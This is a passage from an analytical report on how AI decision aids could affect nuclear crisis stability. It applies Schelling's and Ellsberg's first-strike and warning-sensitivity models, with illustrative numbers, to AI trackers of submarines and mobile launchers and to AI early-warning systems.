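# AI decision aids and the stability of nuclear deterrence

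## Nuclear deterrence, crisis stability and the AI tools in question

Nuclear deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons. In a crisis, their leaders would have to use radar tracks, satellite images and intelligence reports to judge, possibly within minutes, whether an attack was coming, what the opponent intended and how to respond. Artificial intelligence can now do part of that work. An AI decision aid, or AI advisor, is software that provides assessments, forecasts or recommendations to a human who keeps the authority to decide. Analysts disagree about whether such aids make nuclear war in a crisis more or less likely, and their disagreement depends on strategic ideas much older than the software.

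### Deterrence by retaliation

A threat to retaliate is a weak deterrent if a surprise attack could destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. Deterrence therefore depends on a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can still inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. The usual example is missile submarines, which are very hard to find at sea, but mobile launchers on land serve the same purpose. When both sides have such forces and both know it, an attack would also ruin the attacker, a condition strategists call mutually assured destruction. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) partly credits this condition for the relative peace among nuclear-armed states in the twentieth century. The paper adds that it eventually led both the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce the role of pre-emptive attack in their war plans.

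Equal numbers of weapons do not by themselves produce this condition. Two states with a hundred missiles each, all at known and unprotected sites, are evenly matched, yet each has reason to fear the other because whichever fires first may disarm its rival. The economist Thomas Schelling concluded that weapons fit only for destroying cities are safer for both sides to own than weapons that can destroy the opponent's weapons, because the latter reward striking first. In the 1950s, the US Navy made a related case for submarines, arguing that a president whose missiles are safe under the sea does not have to choose between launching at once and never launching.

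Two states that both want to avoid war can still end up fighting. A leader may doubt that the country's forces would survive an attack, come to believe that one is imminent, and strike first out of fear. A conflict may also escalate without any leader intending it. Horowitz and colleagues call escalation accidental when a state commits an escalatory act without meaning to, through a malfunction, human error or loose control over its forces. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not know that the act crosses a line its adversary cares about. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, though they do find historical cases of unintended escalation. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) attributes several past nuclear false alarms to technical failures.

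In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) assume that the most likely paths to nuclear use run through a major conventional war. India and Pakistan came closer to such a war than nuclear powers usually do in May 2025, when a conflict of a few days grew to include Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) includes that conflict in its bleak account of the current setting, along with the expiry in February 2026 of New START, which limited US and Russian strategic forces and has no successor.

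### What "stability" means

Writers on nuclear strategy use "stability" in at least three senses. The first is whether crises begin. The second is whether a crisis, once begun, turns into war. This is usually called crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first out of fear that the other is about to. The third is whether states keep building weapons for fear of falling behind in an arms race.

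An AI aid can make each crisis safer and still raise the overall risk of nuclear war. Leaders who feel sure that no dispute will go nuclear may start more disputes, a problem that strategists call the stability–instability paradox. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a state faces one serious crisis a decade, with a 2 percent chance that it ends in nuclear war. A good warning aid cuts that chance to 1 percent per crisis, but the state's leaders now feel safer and enter three crises a decade. The risk per decade rises from 2 percent to about 3 percent.

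This report therefore has to assess how AI aids affect both the start of crises and their escalation to war. Arms racing plays out over years of procurement, so the report covers it only where it would change what leaders do in a crisis.

### Two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A strategy is a course of action open to a player. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

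Two rivals in a crisis, A and B, can each wait or strike. Each box in the table shows A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B waits | B strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A strikes** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth only 0.5 to the attacker, because even the winner of a nuclear war would suffer terribly, and the victim gets −0.5. If both sides attack at once, each gets 0.

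If A expects B to wait, A gets 1 from waiting and 0.5 from striking, so it waits. If A expects B to strike, A gets −0.5 from waiting and 0 from striking, so it strikes. B reasons in the same way. The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither side randomizes: both wait, or both strike. Both sides prefer peace to every other outcome in the table, but war is still an equilibrium because a state that is certain of an attack does less badly by attacking too. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each believes about the other, and an AI warning or intelligence tool would supply those beliefs.

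The same table shows how a second-strike capability keeps fear of attack from giving either side a reason to strike first. Suppose both sides' forces are so secure that surprise makes no difference to how a war ends, so every box with a strike in it is worth 0 to both. Waiting then earns A 1 if B waits and 0 if B strikes, while striking earns 0 either way. A therefore never does worse by waiting, whatever it believes about B.

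AI could also weaken this protection. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general who once headed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, writes that it would be especially destabilising if AI let a state reliably locate its rival's mobile launchers and submerged submarines. The rival would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, and the temptation to strike first would grow. Horowitz and colleagues agree that machine learning might help with the search but caution that a disarming strike requires finding and tracking targets in real time, which limits what better data processing can achieve.

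Many disputes between nuclear powers look more like the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. A driver who swerves while the other holds course is humiliated, and if neither swerves both die. Each side therefore wants to hold on if the other will yield and yield if the other will hold on, whereas in the first-strike game each wants to match the other. A territorial dispute fits this model when each government wants the other to back down but would rather give way than fight a nuclear war. Hardly anyone would believe a leader who threatened to start that war deliberately, so states apply pressure through brinkmanship, which means raising a shared risk that events will run out of control into nuclear war. Success then depends on guessing how much risk the opponent will bear, and an AI forecast of the opponent would change that guess.

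### What the aids would do

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of attacks and order nuclear use. US doctrine, as Shanahan sets it out, divides command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces to carry them out. The decision aids discussed here mostly support monitoring, planning and the preparation of decisions.

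Early warning is the most concrete case. Existing US systems already detect and track possible missile launches semi-automatically, Agahi writes, and human operators interpret the results. AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that indicate a faulty sensor. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software to fuse "fragmented sensor data" into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. The unit complained that existing tools have difficulty distinguishing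 closely spaced objects. This was a request for proposals, due on September 24, so it is evidence only of what the Pentagon wants.

Intelligence assessment is slower work and leaves more to interpretation. An analyst might ask whether a rival's missile units are leaving their bases for an exercise or for war, and an AI aid could sift far more images and reports than a team of people could. Forecasting the opponent goes further, to what the other side wants and would do next. Agahi argues that software may recognise a launch very well and still lack the political and military context that would show whether it is a threat. An aid could also draft possible responses and set out their likely consequences. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure might receive lists of responses that omit the more creative ways out of a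 crisis.

McDonnell and colleagues list analysis, planning and decision support among the uses of AI that could raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on who uses them, how and for what. They describe a proposal by the analyst Jaganath Sankaran for a system whose only function, when everyone fears an incoming attack, would be to make the case that no attack is happening. The same kind of software could just as well make the case that an attack is under way.

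All of these tools differ from an automated launch system, which could fire nuclear weapons without a further human decision once someone had switched it on. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which Russia still has, reportedly allows for some automated operation. Perry World House observes that public discussion tends to start with an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, although governments have found that scenario fairly easy to disavow. In 2024, for example, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear use. Disavowing automated launch does not restrict decision aids, and a human with full authority over nuclear use may still start a war because of a mistaken assessment.

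### How far adoption has gone

Computers have helped with nuclear operations since the late 1950s. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a US air-defence network that combined radar tracks of incoming bombers and directed fighters and missiles towards them. Systems of that generation followed human-written if–then rules. Horowitz and colleagues write that such rules work well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones. Machine-learning systems instead learn patterns from data, which makes them more flexible but makes their errors harder to foresee.

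Accounts differ somewhat on how far the newer kind of AI has entered nuclear forces. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal decision procedures. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They noted some progress, however, for instance in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. The Arms Control Association, by contrast, wrote in September that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries "are racing to integrate AI tools" into both conventional and nuclear command systems. In the same month, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as already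 entering parts of the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support.

Scharre and Depp's account fits the known American projects better. The Arms Control Association's editorial calls for restraint but does not name a nuclear command system that runs on AI. The publicly known examples are mostly requests or peripheral uses. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*, from August 2026, reports that the US Air Force wants a single AI interface for missile maintenance data now spread across about 60 disconnected systems. That might help keep old missiles working, but it would not advise a president. Perry World House also argues that militaries adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it.

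US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, is interested in AI, though. Its head, Correll, said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning and command would have "a profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

McDonnell and colleagues found that Russia and China are far less open than the United States about their military uses of AI. In 2023 they reported that Russia was developing AI for early warning and for command systems, partly because its general staff worried that US advances would make Russian retaliatory forces more vulnerable. This fits an earlier prediction by Horowitz and colleagues that the states most afraid of losing their second strike would be the most willing to accept risky automation. If they are right, the pace of US adoption is a poor guide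 to how quickly other states will adopt these tools.

Slow adoption of AI inside nuclear command does not rule out effects on a nuclear crisis, because leaders would also draw on sources outside it. Conventional forces have adopted AI faster. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that the US military used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its 2026 operations in Iran, and that NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System, which supports commanders' awareness and decisions, was fully operational. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) argued that the most consequential risks may come less from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons than from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true".

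In a hypothetical case where no nuclear system uses AI, an image-recognition tool in a conventional headquarters labels a line of trucks as mobile missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst uses a language model to condense the day's reports, and the summary mentions the launchers but omits the tool's confidence score. A briefer passes the summary to the president's advisers, who take it for ordinary intelligence because nobody in the room knows that software identified the trucks.

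Shanahan's 2025 article describes the elements of such a chain: errors that spread from one system to the next, language-model output that enters assessments without attribution, and decision-makers who don't know that AI has shaped their view. He cites no real crisis in which this has happened, so any estimate of how often it would happen is a guess. But militaries or government agencies are already trying out the kind of tool involved in each step, and the chain could still happen if a government kept AI entirely out of its nuclear command system.

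## When striking first looks better than waiting

Leaders who hear that an opponent's missile launchers are leaving their base can make two mistakes. They can wait for an attack that then comes, or they can attack an opponent who would not have attacked. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, compared them to a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may realise this, and either may fire in self-defence. Schelling asked whether these fears can reinforce each other until two rational opponents attack, even if neither had enough reason to at first.

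### Schelling's threshold

Schelling's game is the first-strike game in the table above, except that a successful surprise attack gives the attacker h, the first-strike gain, instead of 0.5, and gives the victim −h. Schelling then adds a chance P that a side attacks when it should not. He doesn't specify the cause, so a leader may be irrational, others may have misread what the leader wants, or someone may launch by mistake. False alarms would add to P. Each side knows its own P and its opponent's.

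Suppose A expects B to hold back, apart from that chance P. If A waits, it gets 1 with probability 1 − P and −h with probability P. If A strikes, it gets h with probability 1 − P and 0 with probability P. Waiting is better when

(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives h − Ph. The term −Ph then cancels, which leaves

P < 1 − h

With h at 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. If P is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 to A and striking is worth 0.4, so A waits. If P is 0.8, waiting is worth −0.2 and striking is worth 0.1, so A strikes.

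Schelling found that the risk jumps when P crosses a threshold, rather than climbing a little with each round of "he thinks that I think". When both sides are below the threshold, B's baseline chance of attacking is too small to make A strike. B can work this out, so B has no reason to fear a pre-emptive attack from A on top of A's own baseline chance. A can work that out too, and further rounds of suspicion add nothing. Above the threshold, A strikes for certain, and B foresees this and strikes as well. This happens even if only one side's P is high enough. For example, both attack if B's baseline chance is 0.8 and A's is only 0.2. Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when he let the players move in turn.

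The result depends on how the players decide. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium below the threshold, and Schelling assumes that two players who both see peace as the best outcome will choose it. He also noted that the fears do compound if people shoot from nerves rather than calculation. As an invented example, suppose each side's chance of attacking is 5 percent plus half of the other side's chance. Both then settle at 10 percent, double the original risk. If each side instead adds 80 percent of the other's chance, both settle at 25 percent. When leaders are nervous, anything that makes the opponent more frightening therefore adds some risk, even far below Schelling's threshold.

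### Ellsberg's critical risk

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, looked at the same decision from one side at a time. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), a leader compares three outcomes: no all-out war, striking first, and striking second after absorbing an attack. Let q be the leader's estimate of the chance that the opponent will strike within some period. The Soviet Union later wrote a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of a US first strike, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), so machine estimates of something like q are not new. Waiting is better as long as q stays below what Ellsberg called the critical risk:

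critical risk = (no war − strike first) / (no war − strike second)

With Schelling's payoffs, Ellsberg's limit becomes (1 − h)/(1 + h), which is 33 percent when h is 0.5 and 11 percent when h is 0.8. These limits are stricter than Schelling's because Ellsberg's attacker always gets the full first-strike payoff, whereas Schelling's gets 0 if both sides attack at the same moment. Ellsberg's version suits a leader who expects an attack next week and could strike today, while Schelling's better fits a leader who fears that the attack is already under way.

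Ellsberg's formula also shows how one side's weapons change the other side's decision. He considered a proposal to put vulnerable, slow-reacting US missiles in Europe. More missiles would make a Soviet first strike slightly less attractive, but they would make striking second much worse for the Soviet Union, because they would be most useful to the United States if it fired first. If, for illustration, the Soviet payoff from striking first drops from 0.5 to 0.45 and the payoff from striking second drops from −0.5 to −1.5, the Soviet critical risk falls from 33 percent to 22 percent. Moscow would then need less evidence of a coming US attack before it preferred to strike. Ellsberg recommended submarines and mobile or hardened missiles instead, because they can retaliate without adding much to a first strike.

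### What an AI tracker would change

Neither model includes an AI advisor, so the extension below and its numbers are illustrative. An AI decision aid could change h by finding the submarines or mobile missiles that would otherwise retaliate. It could also change only what leaders believe about h.

If both sides acquire trackers that actually raise h from 0.5 to 0.8, Schelling's threshold falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. Two rivals who each have a 30 percent baseline chance of attacking would have kept the peace before, but both would now attack.

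If only A has the tracker, A's gain from a surprise attack and B's loss from suffering one both rise to 0.8, while B's gain and A's loss stay at 0.5. A side with gain h and loss l waits when P, the chance that its opponent attacks, is below (1 − h)/(1 − h + l). The table gives this threshold for each side.

| | A waits up to | B waits up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side has the tracker | 50% | 50% |
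| Only A has it | 29% | 38% |
| Both have it | 20% | 20% |

A's tracker lowers both limits, so A would now strike at a baseline chance of 30 percent. B could accept a 30 percent risk, but it knows that A will strike, so it strikes too. Both end up with 0 instead of a good chance of peace, and A would have been better off without its tracker.

A baseline chance of 30 percent is far too high for ordinary times. At 1 percent, h would have to exceed 0.99 for striking first to be the better choice, so a surprise attack would have to be nearly as good as peace. On these assumptions, a tracker matters mainly in a deep crisis or during a conventional war, when P is higher and peace is worth less. Ellsberg listed losses in a limited war as one event that could make waiting less attractive. If such losses cut the value of peace from 1 to 0.6, the threshold with h at 0.5 falls to 17 percent. At that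 lower value of peace, with h at 0.8, striking first is the better choice even for a side that does not fear attack.

### Can AI find the weapons?

To disarm a rival, an attacker has to find almost all of its nuclear weapons at once. Even one surviving submarine matters, because it may carry as many as 200 warheads, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and an AI system has a 95 percent chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all ten is only about 60 percent. If the chance of locating each submarine rises to 99 percent, the chance of locating all ten rises to about 90 percent.

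*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula that shows why this difference matters. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the opponent and D the damage from retaliation if it fails. Ignoring the fixed cost of the attack, striking first makes sense only if the prize is worth at least (1 − π)D/π. If π is 60 percent, the prize must be worth at least two-thirds of D, but if π is 90 percent, a ninth is enough. Improving an aid from good to nearly perfect could therefore greatly change a leader's incentives.

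Mobile launchers on land are the easier target. Satellite cameras can photograph the ground only by day and through fairly clear skies, about 30 percent of the time on average, so persistent tracking requires radar. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe how much cheaper radar satellites have become. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 satellites would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and the system could have imaged a given area at most 40 percent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each covers only about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 design, but hundreds or thousands of them could monitor the Earth's surface persistently, with machine learning used to search the images.

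The side hiding its launchers can respond cheaply by putting netting over roads, building decoys, jamming radars or moving launchers through tunnels. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary semi-truck. Fetter and Sankaran argue that no one could have picked it out among the hundreds of thousands of similar trucks on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite images. Small changes to an object or image can also make image classifiers misidentify it. A rival doesn't need a copy of the classifier to find such changes, because tricks that fool a substitute model often fool the original too. It might also keep its best deceptions out of peacetime exercises, which would leave the AI without examples of them to learn from.

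Better tracking could also give an attacker a reason to strike early. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so an attacker would need to track them only once the defender had gone on alert. Fetter and Sankaran point out that an attacker able to see preparations for dispersal may want to strike before the launchers leave. A defender preparing to move its missiles to safety could therefore provoke an attack.

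Submarines are harder to find. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of a "transparent ocean" in which AI-driven technology reveals their positions. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes one way this might happen. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines, satellites with lasers would search to a depth of about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow whatever they found. But the wakes may be too faint for the radar search to work. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if it already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves.

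In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the technologies and found only one that can improve detection: AI processing of passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise. He judged the improvement evolutionary and considered a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) argues that the new technology will probably protect these submarines more than it endangers them. Russia and China keep theirs in defended waters near home, known as bastions, where they can install and maintain sensors more easily than a distant enemy can. US submarines instead hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Decoys and jamming can add uncertainty at every stage of a search.

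Reports of Chinese progress in detecting submarines do not overturn this. Army Recognition's *China claims artificial intelligence breakthrough threatening the stealth of US nuclear submarines* says that a new Chinese detection system would sharply reduce the survivability of missile submarines if it worked as described. However, DW reports that Western military experts doubt it is an immediate threat. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, finds that China's ability to hunt submarines is improving but uneven. China is building layers of sensors inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, but its ability is much weaker beyond the chain, where US missile submarines have most of their hiding space.

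Stefanick and Pimpale disagree mainly over whether rivals will keep pace. Stefanick expects the United States, Russia and China to improve their sensors in parallel. Pimpale imagines one country with such a large AI lead that, by the mid-2030s, it can design and build military hardware at a tenth of the former cost, while its rivals cannot afford to respond. Even then, missile defences would have to stop whatever survived the strike. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles. Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of a hit, and his scheme calls for about 100,000 more in space. Such a lead is possible, but the case for it depends on several very large projects succeeding together. For now, AI probably raises h somewhat against mobile launchers and very little against submarines in the open ocean, so a state with a few launchers and no submarines at sea has more to fear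 than Russia or China.

### When leaders misjudge h

An aid can be dangerous even when it fails to find targets, if it overstates its accuracy. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program that learned to recognise targets from a sensor viewing a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers switched to a sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above, the program was correct about 25 percent of the time, but its output gave a success rate of 90 percent.

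Suppose a similar error leads A's leaders to put h at 0.8 when it is really 0.5. The baseline chance of attack is 30 percent on both sides, and A's loss if B surprises it is still 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.55 to A. Striking appears to be worth 0.56, so A strikes, although striking is really worth only 0.35. The aid's overconfidence alone has made a safe situation unsafe. An accurate aid can also prevent the same war, if generals believe that h is 0.8 and the aid persuades them that it is 0.5.

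*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a cycle in which people at first overrate a new technology and may later trust it less than it deserves. Both errors are harmful in most uses, but distrust of an AI system that accurately tracks a rival's nuclear weapons helps deterrence, because leaders who doubt that a first strike would work have less reason to order one. They would have good grounds for doubt, since nobody can rehearse a simultaneous attack on every submarine and launcher a rival owns. Lalwani asked whether a president would accept without question an AI system's claim to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

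A calm president probably would not strike first. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, drew on history and cognitive science to consider how leaders might decide under greater stress. He concluded that desperate leaders might reject one option because of its worst case and seize on another because of its best. They could come to believe that going second would be far worse than going first, even when their country would not survive either way. Davis suggested that staff prepare information displays in advance to counter such ideas. An AI aid could do the same by showing, next to any estimate of success, how much destruction would follow if a few enemy weapons survived.

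B's beliefs also matter. If B wrongly thinks that A has a working tracker and trusts it, B will assume that the middle row of the table describes the true situation. At a baseline chance of 30 percent, B will expect A to strike and so will strike first. Pimpale argues that even before any such system exists, states that expect to lose their deterrent may enlarge their arsenals and shorten the time they allow for decisions.

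### Why a state might limit its own surprise

An attacker may also fail to achieve surprise. Schelling let Q stand for the chance of achieving it, so an attack on a waiting opponent is worth Qh on average, and the threshold becomes 1 − Qh. With h at 0.8, the threshold is 20 percent when both rivals are certain to achieve surprise and rises to 60 percent when each has an even chance.

A state can gain by lowering its own Q even if its rival does nothing. If rivals A and B each have h at 0.8, certain surprise and a 30 percent baseline chance of attacking, both are over the threshold, so both attack and get 0. Suppose A visibly cuts its own chance of surprise to one half. By the same reasoning as in the table, A will then wait as long as B's baseline chance is below 43 percent, and B will wait as long as A's is below 33 percent. Both baselines are 30 percent, so both wait. A's expected payoff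 rises from 0 to about 0.41, and B's rises to about 0.57. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each want a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should pay for it, because otherwise they cannot do business.

Restraint works only if the rival can see it. A government can dismantle missiles in view of foreign satellites, but it would struggle to prove that it had not trained a model to find the rival's launchers. Limits on the forces that would use the model's output are easier to observe. Stefanick cites a recommendation that the United States consider limiting its anti-submarine operations against Chinese missile submarines, even if doing so gave up some of its advantage in a conventional war.

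## How better warning can raise or lower the risk of war

Schelling's first game treats each side's chance of attacking by mistake as fixed. Governments can change that chance by deciding how much evidence of an incoming attack their forces need before responding. In 1956 a RAND group led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter recommended that US bombers take off on early warning and continue to their targets only if they received a further order. Wohlstetter accepted that bombers would then take off on false alarms, because a force that ignored doubtful signals might also ignore a real attack. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, imagined Soviet bombers taking off just as an American fleet launched by mistake approached. The two fleets would meet over the Arctic, and each would conclude that an attack had begun.

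*Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) describes how Schelling turned these worries into a second model. His first game was all-or-nothing, and in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) he wanted a model in which fears of surprise build up gradually. In the second model, each side responds to danger by making its warning system more sensitive, which also makes that side more likely to attack by mistake.

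Schelling's model contains no AI. The extension below treats an AI aid as an improvement in the warning system, and its numbers are illustrative.

### Two errors and one setting

In Schelling's example, a warning system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. The detection rate, d, is the chance that the system recognises a real attack in time. The false-alarm attack probability, b, is the chance that a side attacks because of a false alarm, so it does not include alarms that an officer checks and dismisses.

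If a government demands less evidence before it responds, d and b both rise. Its technology determines the curve linking the two, and the government can only choose a point on that curve. Better sensors or software lower b for the same d.

Each side also has a baseline chance, s, of attacking for reasons that have nothing to do with false alarms. Its total attack probability is

P = s + b − sb

If s is 8 percent and b is 2 percent, for example, P is 9.84 percent. The payoffs are those of the first game, and an attack that the victim detects in time counts as simultaneous, so it is worth 0 to both sides. Writing A's quantities plainly and B's with a prime, A's expected value is

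(1 − P)(1 − P′) + P(1 − P′)h(1 − d′) − P′(1 − P)h(1 − d)

The first term is the chance that neither side attacks. The second is what A gains if it attacks and B fails to notice in time, and the third is what A loses if B attacks and A fails to notice.

B's value contains the same two surprise terms with their signs reversed. If the attack probabilities are held fixed, B loses whatever A gains from better detection. False-alarm attacks reduce the chance of peace for both sides. When the two sides are identical, the surprise terms cancel and each side's value is (1 − P)², the chance that neither attacks. Schelling compared the situation to an economy with two products: security against surprise, which harms the buyer's rival, and security against false alarms, which helps the rival.

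### Choosing the sensitivity

Suppose A considers making its system slightly more sensitive. Call the number of points that b rises for each extra point of d the price of detection. A should keep raising d as long as the price is below

P′h(1 − b) / [(1 − P′)(1 − h(1 − d′)) − P′h(1 − d)]

The numerator reflects the harm that more detection prevents, which depends on how likely B is to attack and how much a surprise attack would hurt A. The denominator is A's loss from attacking by mistake. A gives up peace for a chance of surprising B, but also avoids the loss it would have suffered if B had been about to attack anyway.

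The fraction equals 0.123 when h is 0.8, the baseline is 8 percent on both sides, and both systems have d = 0.5 and b = 0. A would therefore accept an increase of about 1.2 percentage points in the probability of a false-alarm attack in exchange for a 10-point increase in detection.

A's baseline chance of attacking does not appear in the fraction because, as Schelling explains, A's warning system matters only in cases where A would otherwise have held back. B's baseline matters because it is part of P′.

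### How fear passes from one side to the other

When B becomes more likely to attack, P′ rises, and A will accept a higher b in exchange for better detection. A makes its system more sensitive, which raises its b and gives B a reason to do the same. Schelling called this process a "multiplier", a term from economics, and worked out when it settles. If a side's response is the number of points it adds to its own b for each point the other adds, the rounds shrink when the product of the two responses is less than 1. If each side adds half a point, like the nervous leaders in the earlier example, the product is 0.25, and a one-point shock to A's b ends as a rise of 1.33 points for A and 0.67 for B. If each side added more than a full point, the product would exceed 1 and every round would be larger than the last.

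The resting point need not be safe. Wilson used arbitrarily chosen numbers to solve a case in which h is 0.4 and b can range from 40 to 70 percent. At the only stable resting point in that range, b is about 68 percent for both sides, close to the worst their systems can do.

There is also a brake on the process, which Schelling noted briefly. When B makes its system more sensitive, it gets better at detecting attacks, so a mistaken attack by A is less likely to catch B off guard and costs A more. Differentiating the fraction above shows when this brake outweighs the fear. A responds to B's greater sensitivity by reducing its own if the price B pays for extra detection is below

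P′h(1 − b′) / (1 − h(1 − d′))

which is about 0.11 at the starting values used here.

Both effects appear with a smoother curve, b = 0.1d² for each side, with h still at 0.8 and both baselines at 8 percent. Both sides settle at a detection rate of about 0.74 and a false-alarm attack probability, b, of 5.5 percent. If a political crisis then raises A's baseline to 9.1 percent but leaves its warning system unchanged, B raises its detection rate to 0.80, and its b climbs to 6.4 percent. A then raises its own b by only about 0.1 percentage point, because B has become better at detecting attacks as well as more dangerous. In this example, a side adjusts its warning system much more when its rival's baseline rises than when its rival's warning system becomes more sensitive.

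Schelling assumes that each side treats the other's current setting as fixed, even though both keep adjusting. Wilson points out that Schelling's teacher, William Fellner, had criticised the same assumption in an old model of two competing firms, because each firm would keep finding that its expectations were wrong. This objection weakens Schelling's account of how the two sides adjust more than his account of where they end up, because a stable resting point of the adjustment process is also an equilibrium of another game he considered, in which the two sides cannot see each other's settings and choose only once.

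### A better detector that makes both sides worse off

Suppose the old warning system causes no false-alarm attacks up to a detection rate (d) of 0.5. Beyond that, each extra point of detection adds half a point to the chance of a false-alarm attack (b). With a new AI aid, the system also causes no false-alarm attacks up to 0.5, but each extra point of detection then adds only 0.05 points to b until d reaches 0.9, and a full point after that. The aided system is never worse than the old one at the same detection rate, and it is always better above 0.5. At 0.9, b is 2 percent with the aid and 20 percent without it.

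This example keeps h at 0.8 and both baselines at 8 percent, and treats the two sides' mistakes as independent. A side with the old system stays at a detection rate of 0.5, because the next point of detection brings a loss of 0.5 and a gain of only about 0.12. A side with the aid moves up to 0.9, where the loss from going further becomes too large.

| | A's value | B's value | Chance that at least one side attacks |
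| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side has the aid | 0.846 | 0.846 | 15.4% |
| Only A has it | 0.860 | 0.799 | 17.1% |
| Both have it | 0.813 | 0.813 | 18.7% |

A does better with an aid whether or not B has one. Acquiring it raises A's payoff from 0.846 to 0.860 if B has no aid, and from 0.799 to 0.813 if B has one. B faces the same choice, so both acquire the aid and both end up worse off, with 0.813 each instead of 0.846, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

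The aid does no harm if both sides leave it at 0.5. Each side turns it up because the extra detection protects it from surprise, while part of the harm from its extra false alarms falls on its rival. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies false positives as the way AI in early warning could raise the risk of war. In this example, the risk rises even though the AI produces fewer false positives than the old system would at the same detection rate.

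The risk rises because each side separately decides that more detection is worth having, not because of the multiplier. At a price of 0.05, the brake is stronger than the multiplier, so A's aid reduces what B will pay for detection from 0.123 to 0.100.

The payoffs treat losing the chance to launch a surprise attack as a loss, which looks doubtful because a government that does not intend to attack might not see it as one. This accounts for half of the 0.047 that B loses when A alone adopts the aid. But the dilemma remains if a successful surprise attack is worth nothing to the attacker and still costs the victim 0.8. Each side's value is then 0.817 if neither has the aid and 0.806 if both do. If only one side has it, that side gets 0.824 and its rival gets 0.793.

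The two governments could in principle agree to keep their aids set at 0.5, but Schelling saw why this would be hard to enforce. The setting depends on how long officers will wait to be sure and what risks they will accept in an emergency, neither of which the other government can observe. A violation that made a difference would result in war, and it would then be too late to object.

### When better warning lowers the risk

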